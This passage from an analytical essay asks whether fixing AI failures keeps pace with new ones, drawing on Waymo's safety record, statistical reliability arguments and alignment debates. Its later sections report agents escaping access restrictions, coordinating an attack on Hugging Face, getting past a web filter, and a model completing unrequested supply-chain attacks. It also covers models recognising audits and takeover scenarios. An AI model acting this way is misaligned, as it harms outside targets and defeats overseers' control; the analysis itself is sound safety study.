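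The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. A chatbot's developers would have to cover both, because anyone can type an attack into a text box.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

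| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

For serious injuries and deaths, that means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government, whoever was at fault. The human crash rates used for comparison come from police reports and mileage statistics for the same counties, weighted toward the districts where the taxis drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police. The method went through peer review for *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered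 56.7 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

This is strong evidence that the taxis crash less than human drivers do in the places where the taxis already operate. The comparison leaves out freeways and combines all versions of the software. The total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. None of the cities has much snow, so the record is no evidence of how the taxis will handle winter in Detroit, which BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* lists among the cities that Waymo planned to enter.

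### The school buses

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop sign out. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus in September 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been injured.

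*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation of why its taxis drove past stopped school buses. Waymo had designed the taxis not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A taxi would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be in the way, and drive on before the bus had switched off its lights. The hazard arose without a malfunction, so it is the kind that ISO 21448 describes. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025, which suggests that an upgrade introduced the fault. If so, the 100 million miles that the taxis had driven by July did not test the faulty software.

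Waymo finished updating the software by 17 November. Its safety chief told reporters that the taxis now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In December, Waymo formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, although it had already installed the update. By then, the Austin district had counted at least five more violations since the update, BGR reports.

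The district had asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have narrowed the operational design domain and removed nearly every hazard involving school buses, including any that nobody had discovered yet. Waymo would also have lost about eight hours of service each school day. The company refused, according to SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?*.

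On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was investigating whether the repair had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The repair didn't remove the fault, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period since then is longer and more people were watching for them. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation.

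### How much a safe record justifies

Suppose 90% of new airliner types have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every hundred flights. Strigini (2025) uses these numbers to show that a passenger on a newly certified type faces about a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the type is a bad one. Every safe flight lowers that chance, because a bad type would soon have had an accident.

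*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method for calculating how much further operation a record of safe operation justifies. The method needs one prior belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. It uses whichever failure rate for a faulty system gives the most pessimistic answer, so it needs no assumption about how often such a system would fail.

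Let k be the size of the next step, as a multiple of the operation so far, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the operation so far without a mishap. Then

chance that the next step is free of mishaps = (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

The numerator is the chance of a clean record through the end of the next step, and the denominator is the chance of a clean record so far. If P is 90% and the next step is five times as long as the record, the result reaches its minimum of 94% when x is 0.69. The worst fault is one rare enough to have caused no failures so far but common enough to cause one in the next step.

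The table shows how large a step the method allows if the decision-maker wants 95% confidence that it will go well.

| Prior belief that there is no dangerous fault | Largest next step, compared with operation so far |
|---|---|
| 7% | One twenty-fifth |
| 50% | One fifth |
| 82% | The same amount |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 93% | 10 times |
| Just under 95% | 100 times |

Suppose the shop's chatbot has paid 1,000 refunds without a mishap. If the staff were 50% sure beforehand that the refund tool had no dangerous fault, they can allow 200 more refunds, then 240, and so on, reaching a total of 100,000 in 26 steps. If they were 90% sure, they can allow 3,000 more, then 12,000, and they pass 100,000 in four steps.

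The 95% applies to each step separately, assuming the earlier steps went well. Staff who began at 50% still face up to a 50% chance of a mishap at some point. With small steps, they will probably find a common fault while the chatbot is still paying few refunds.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for a year can run for another five years. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the same allowance lasts √6 − 1 years, or about 17 months.

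The calculation holds only if the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a driverless truck in a mine, but that cars sold to the public meet the condition only between upgrades. Developers can keep counting the old record after an upgrade if they can show convincingly that the upgrade made nothing worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on such arguments, but the school bus fault suggests they are hard to support.

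Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a second city that is probably, but not certainly, at least as safe as the first. Under pessimistic assumptions, safe miles in the first city initially raise confidence in safety in the second, but a great many of them lower it, probably because a very long clean record is evidence that the first city is unusually easy. At that point, only miles driven in the second city can establish whether the system is safe there.

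A single mishap invalidates the argument because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no dangerous fault" with "a failure rate below some very low limit", which works for short periods of operation. A language model would need that version, and "mishap" would have to mean a serious failure, since every chatbot gets some answers wrong.

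### Staged release and renewable safety cases

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a similar approach for neural networks, in which developers monitor the system after deployment and relax the restrictions as their confidence grows. Language model developers already use several restrictions of this kind.

One way to keep use within tested conditions is to release a system in stages, as OpenAI did with the limited internal use of its long-running model in 2026. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also had a trial, but the next step was much larger. If 100,000 people had tried the update for a week, the first week with 500 million users would have involved 5,000 times as much use. To be 95% confident in a step that large, OpenAI would have needed to be almost 95% confident before the trial began.

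Developers can also limit a model's permissions. In Cartagena and Teixeira's 2026 experiments, for example, software blocked forbidden tool calls. But the limits have to hold even when the model tries to get around them. OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions on outside access.

Developers can restrict who uses a system to protect vulnerable people, as Character.AI did when it decided in 2025 to end open-ended role play for under-18s. They can also reserve some uses for trusted people, as Anthropic intends to do with high-risk hacking requests to Claude Fable 5. Even if security professionals use that access safely, it may not be safe to give it to everyone.

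A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo evaluates every new version of its software before release. Bishop and colleagues cite American guidance under which developers update the safety case with evidence from actual operation. OpenAI did part of this in 2026, when its safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra presented new simulation results for each model.

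The shop's safety case would have to list the conditions it depends on, so that the staff know what to recheck when one changes. If they raise the refund limit from $40 to $400, their evidence about misquoted opening hours still holds. But a thief who spends $1,400 worth of time on an attack now recovers it after four refunds instead of 35, so the evidence about attackers is out of date. The arrival of the teenagers should also trigger a review, but nobody at the shop decides on that change, so the staff will notice it only if they keep measuring who writes and about what.

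### When users choose the tasks

The shop can limit its chatbot to questions about orders. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT has no natural limit, because its users choose the tasks. Microsoft, for example, found that people used Bing's chatbot for entertainment. If a developer listed the topics it had tested, users would probably ask about other topics on the first day.

Developers can limit an assistant's permissions and access even when they can't limit topics. An assistant with no access to payments can't send money, whatever the conversation is about. Software can check an account, an amount or a time of day much more reliably than it can judge whether a conversation has become dangerous. The Austin school district's request relied on the same idea, since a taxi's software doesn't have to handle school buses correctly to keep the taxi parked until 9:30.

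This reply is convincing when the harm requires an action, such as making a payment or deleting a file. It is much weaker when the words themselves do the harm, as when a chatbot confirms a delusion, because a chatbot has to be able to write. Limits on access can still prevent some of that harm. For example, Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats regardless of topic.

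## Whether fixing converges while new failures keep arriving

The shop can cap refunds, but it will keep adding tools, and so will the developers of general-purpose assistants. Each new tool can bring new failures while staff are still fixing old ones. Whether the fixes catch up depends on how fast new failures arrive, how long each one takes to fix, and how much damage it does in the meantime.

### Arrivals and removals

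Suppose a new failure modes appear in the chatbot each month, and the staff remove a fraction r of the open ones, meaning those they haven't yet repaired. Then

open next month = (1 − r) × open this month + a

The number stops changing when removals equal arrivals, which happens at

open = a / r

If each month ten new failure modes appear and staff fix half of the open ones, the number of open modes settles at 20, because each stays open for two months on average.

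The table starts with a backlog of 100 open modes, and the staff remove half of the open ones each month.

| Months | No new arrivals | Ten arrivals a month | Arrivals start at ten and grow 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 30 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 21 | 26 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 33 |
| 24 | 0 | 20 | 59 |

The last two columns look almost the same in the first three months. Staff who see their list shrink from 100 to 31 could reasonably think they are winning, although in two years the list will be nearly twice as long.

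If arrivals grow by a fraction g each month, the number of open modes approaches (1 + g)/(r + g) times that month's arrivals, or 1.9 times with the numbers above. The number of open modes then grows as fast as arrivals do. Faster repairs reduce it, but it stops growing only if the average time a mode stays open keeps shrinking as fast as arrivals grow.

This assumes that the staff can always repair half of the open modes. If ten arrive each month and the staff can repair at most eight, the backlog grows by two a month. The staff also can't repair modes they haven't noticed. If they repair half of the known modes each month and notice a tenth of the hidden ones, their list still settles at 20, but another 100 modes remain hidden.

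Fixes also change how many new failure modes appear. If one repair in five introduces a new mode, the number of unfixed modes settles at 25 instead of 20. If earlier fixes prevent 60% of new modes, only four appear each month and the number settles at eight. But if new modes would otherwise grow by 5% a month, they would more than triple in two years, and fixes would then have to prevent 69% of them to keep the rate at ten a month.

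All these numbers are invented. A developer could estimate a and r from its own incident log, but only for failures that somebody noticed.

### When one failure is enough

In the best case, the staff notice every failure and repair its cause at once. Each fault can then cause only one failure, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation, so ten new faults a month cause at most ten failures a month in the long run. This is an excellent result if the failures are minor, such as misquoted opening hours.

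Even if fixing keeps up with new faults, a single failure could do irreversible damage. Suppose one new fault in 1,000 does such damage the first time it causes a failure, and every fault eventually causes one. If ten new faults arrive each month, there is a 70% chance that at least one of these damaging faults arrives within ten years. Perfect repairs don't lower that chance, because they come after the damage.

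A decline in new faults limits the total risk of irreversible damage only if it is fast enough. If the number of new faults drops by 5% every month, only about 200 ever arrive, and the total chance of irreversible damage is 18%. If the monthly number instead halves each time the system's age doubles, every doubling brings the same number of new faults and adds the same risk. Irreversible damage is then almost certain eventually, even though the monthly number keeps falling.

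In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) separates out the easier case, calling a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Refunds of up to $40 fit this definition, since the shop can afford a few bad ones while it learns from them. An agent that can delete all the shop's records creates a high-stakes situation. Narrower permissions can make such a situation low-stakes, as long as the system can't get around them.

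### The argument against convergence

The case that repeated fixing won't produce a safe system has four premises:

1. The abilities and uses of AI systems keep expanding.
2. This expansion creates failures outside the support of earlier tests.
3. Fixes for earlier failures don't reach the new ones.
4. Some new failures do severe damage before anyone has seen them.

The argument depends on all three premises. If systems stopped gaining abilities, tools and users, the results for a fixed operational profile would apply again. If fixes for earlier failures also prevented new ones, few new failures would occur. If no failure did severe damage the first time, the staff could learn from all of them.

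### How fast uses expand

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. On catastrophic risks, he thinks "we have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor argue in their paper of the same name that organisations won't trust a system with consequential decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. If so, the rate of new failures would grow slowly where failures would do the most harm. In their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they propose ways to make society more resilient without restricting what companies can release.

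Aviation is the best precedent for this view. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights, although airlines have kept adding routes and new types of aircraft. But after each crash, investigators had time to find the cause before it affected most other aircraft. The same post warns that human institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances, so we can't rely on existing ones alone to keep AI safe.

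Narayanan's objection is stronger for uses than for abilities. Although time horizons have doubled about every four months, a hospital may still take years to let an agent change prescriptions. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented it.

The pace at which new failures arrive is also partly a choice. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. That figure is a judgement, but in making it Greenblatt assumes that people can change both how failures arrive and how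 they are fixed.

### How many of the failures are new

Some expansions of an AI system create new kinds of failure, but others create hardly any. Four ChatGPT releases brought only one significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's researchers knew of. Lasting memory and contact between agents, however, brought kinds that no test of a single conversation could reveal. A developer who replaces a model should therefore expect fewer new kinds of failure than one who gives it memory, a payment tool and other agents to work with.

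### Whether fixes reach them

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and learning from each one, depends on fixes for one system carrying over to the next. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as people. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

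The best evidence for this optimism comes from Anthropic, a competitor. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how the company's models improved during 2025. In its tests, an auditing model puts the tested model in an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and another model judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned in September than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had been in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. To address agentic misalignment, one serious problem, the team added some training examples and scenarios, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

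So r can be high for failures that researchers can describe and provoke. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being audited. He thinks this effect was minor, because when Anthropic removed a training dataset that had taught Opus 4.5 to recognise tests, the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

He also limits his claim to models whose work people can still read and understand. Beyond that point, developers would be improving a score they can't inspect and don't fully trust. He considers this problem unsolved. In the terms of the model, r falls because staff can no longer tell which outputs are failures. His colleague Evan Hubinger takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though he considers most current models pretty well aligned.

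Leike proposes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy, and letting it work on the harder problem. Repairs might then speed up as new failures arrive faster. A reader objected in a comment on his post that many copies of one model would make the same subtle errors of judgement, with no independent researchers to catch them. Knight and Leveson's program versions shared errors even though different people wrote them.

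*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* extends the idea to a chain in which each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor. It argues that this replaces one huge shift with many small ones, because the effort put into oversight grows with ability. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a single leap, but small risks add up over the chain as they do in a long task. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 37% of the time. For the chain to work, later generations must detect and correct earlier errors, and the first generation must be trustworthy enough to try to correct errors at all.

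### Severe failures that nobody has seen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the severe case can't be tested safely. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers have to align superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, before it is able to kill everyone. The alignment then has to hold once it is able to. Their analogy is a co-worker who might become dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because he knows the townspeople can still stop him.

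No safe test can include a situation where the AI could actually take over. That situation therefore has a share of zero in the failure sum for every safe test, and reweighting old results can't show how often the AI would fail in it. Developers could try to fool a model into believing it could take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model that falls for this is less capable than one that would see through it, so developers would still be testing the wrong system.

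Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, discusses two NASA space probes. NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth could fully reproduce those months. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that it could be repaired by radio. In 1982, an update to its battery software accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, which reduced r to zero because the lander could never receive another update.

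Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) agrees that there may be a first critical try, which he ties to the first point at which AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. But he points out that developers can still learn from less severe failures. For example, they may catch an AI trying to take over. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by learning from safer situations that were similar enough. He thinks the real worry is that there may be no such situations for AI, and that this needs its own argument.

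Carlsmith also considers whether the critical moment might never come for any single AI because the rest of the world stays powerful enough to stop it. Several AIs could still take over together, or disempower people by seeking power separately at about the same time. The chance that two escaped agents are loose at once depends heavily on the time between their escapes. If people correct half of all open problems each month, the first agent has a 1.6% chance of still being loose when the second escapes six months later, but a 93% chance if the second escapes after three days.

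Carlsmith suggests preventing AIs from coordinating as one line of defence. The July attack shows the risk of relying on this, because hundreds of supposedly isolated agents coordinated within hours. The agents were far from able to take over anything, and investigators could study what had gone wrong, which supports his point about learning from lesser failures.

Much of this dispute is about how much earlier systems can teach us. Yudkowsky accepts that they teach us something but doubts that it is enough. One reader replying to his post says that answering him by praising experiments is like being asked whether the month's painting sales will cover the rent and answering that selling paintings brings in money. Another objects that Yudkowsky's analogies can't establish how much carries over from weaker AI to stronger AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he doesn't consider the problem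 impossible for human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment as one of three open questions on which his and Soares's thesis depends.

Existing experiments can't show whether fixing converges while new failures keep arriving, because they measured transfer between benchmarks, tools and forms of attack. That uncertainty matters when a company decides whether to release a model. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That rule is sensible for a low-stakes product, but if a failure does irreversible damage the first time it happens, the evidence may not appear until the damage is done.

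### What incident databases can show

An incident database should in principle show whether new failures are arriving more slowly. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in a 2021 paper on preventing repeated AI failures, collects reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The 2024 incidents included fake intimate images and chatbots allegedly implicated in a teenager's suicide.

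The count of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × rate of harm × chance that someone reports it

If use doubled in that year and reporting stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. If neither changed, it rose by 56%. So we can't tell from the count alone whether using AI became safer or more dangerous.

Trends in the types of incident are also unreliable because newspapers are more likely to report a new kind of failure, such as the first chatbot that invents a refund policy, than a repeat of an old one. Suppose a year has ten incidents of new kinds and 990 repeats, and the database picks up half of the new ones and 2% of the repeats. New kinds then make up about 20% of its entries but only 1% of actual incidents. A Good-Turing estimate based on such a database would greatly overestimate how many new kinds are still to come.

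Private failures hardly appear in the incident database. At the rate Sharma and colleagues measured, about 1,100 of their 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. That is nearly five times the number of incidents of all types that the database recorded for 2024.

An incident database is better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it does. Researchers could also use it to test fixes, by building tests and safeguards only from incidents before a certain date and then measuring what share of later incidents these would have caught. If that share rose from year to year, it would be evidence that fixes are catching up, although the bias towards novel incidents would make the share look too low.

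### OpenAI after July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its repairs to the long-running model had worked, and that models that did better on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in use. According to its later technical report, the company found that same day that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that another escape occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block access to outside websites and put questions to another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites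 during the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The record doesn't prove that the July repairs failed. They were for one long-running model in limited internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, and the September agent was still in training. After July, OpenAI was also running more capable models and watching them more closely, so it would probably have found more incidents even if the failure rate had stayed the same. Nobody outside the company knows how many hours of agent work produced these few cases. The shelved release is also ambiguous,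 because it shows both that the problem persisted and that testing caught it before the public got the model.

How we count the incidents depends on how widely we define a failure mode. An agent got past restrictions on outside access before the July report, in the Hugging Face attack, and again in September. If these all count as one failure mode, it stayed open throughout, and the problem is that it wasn't fixed. If each gap in the restrictions is a separate mode, OpenAI may have closed every gap it found, and the problem is that agents kept finding new ones. The wider definition is more useful for deciding what to do next, because closing one gap evidently didn't stop agents from looking for another.

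Comparisons of two models under the same conditions avoid some of these problems, but they disagree. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many of the more serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the opposite trend in AISI's tests, which ran in a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, by tampering with software that others would install. It did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These rates count only completed attacks, so Astra may have tried more often than Sol or just succeeded more often when it tried.
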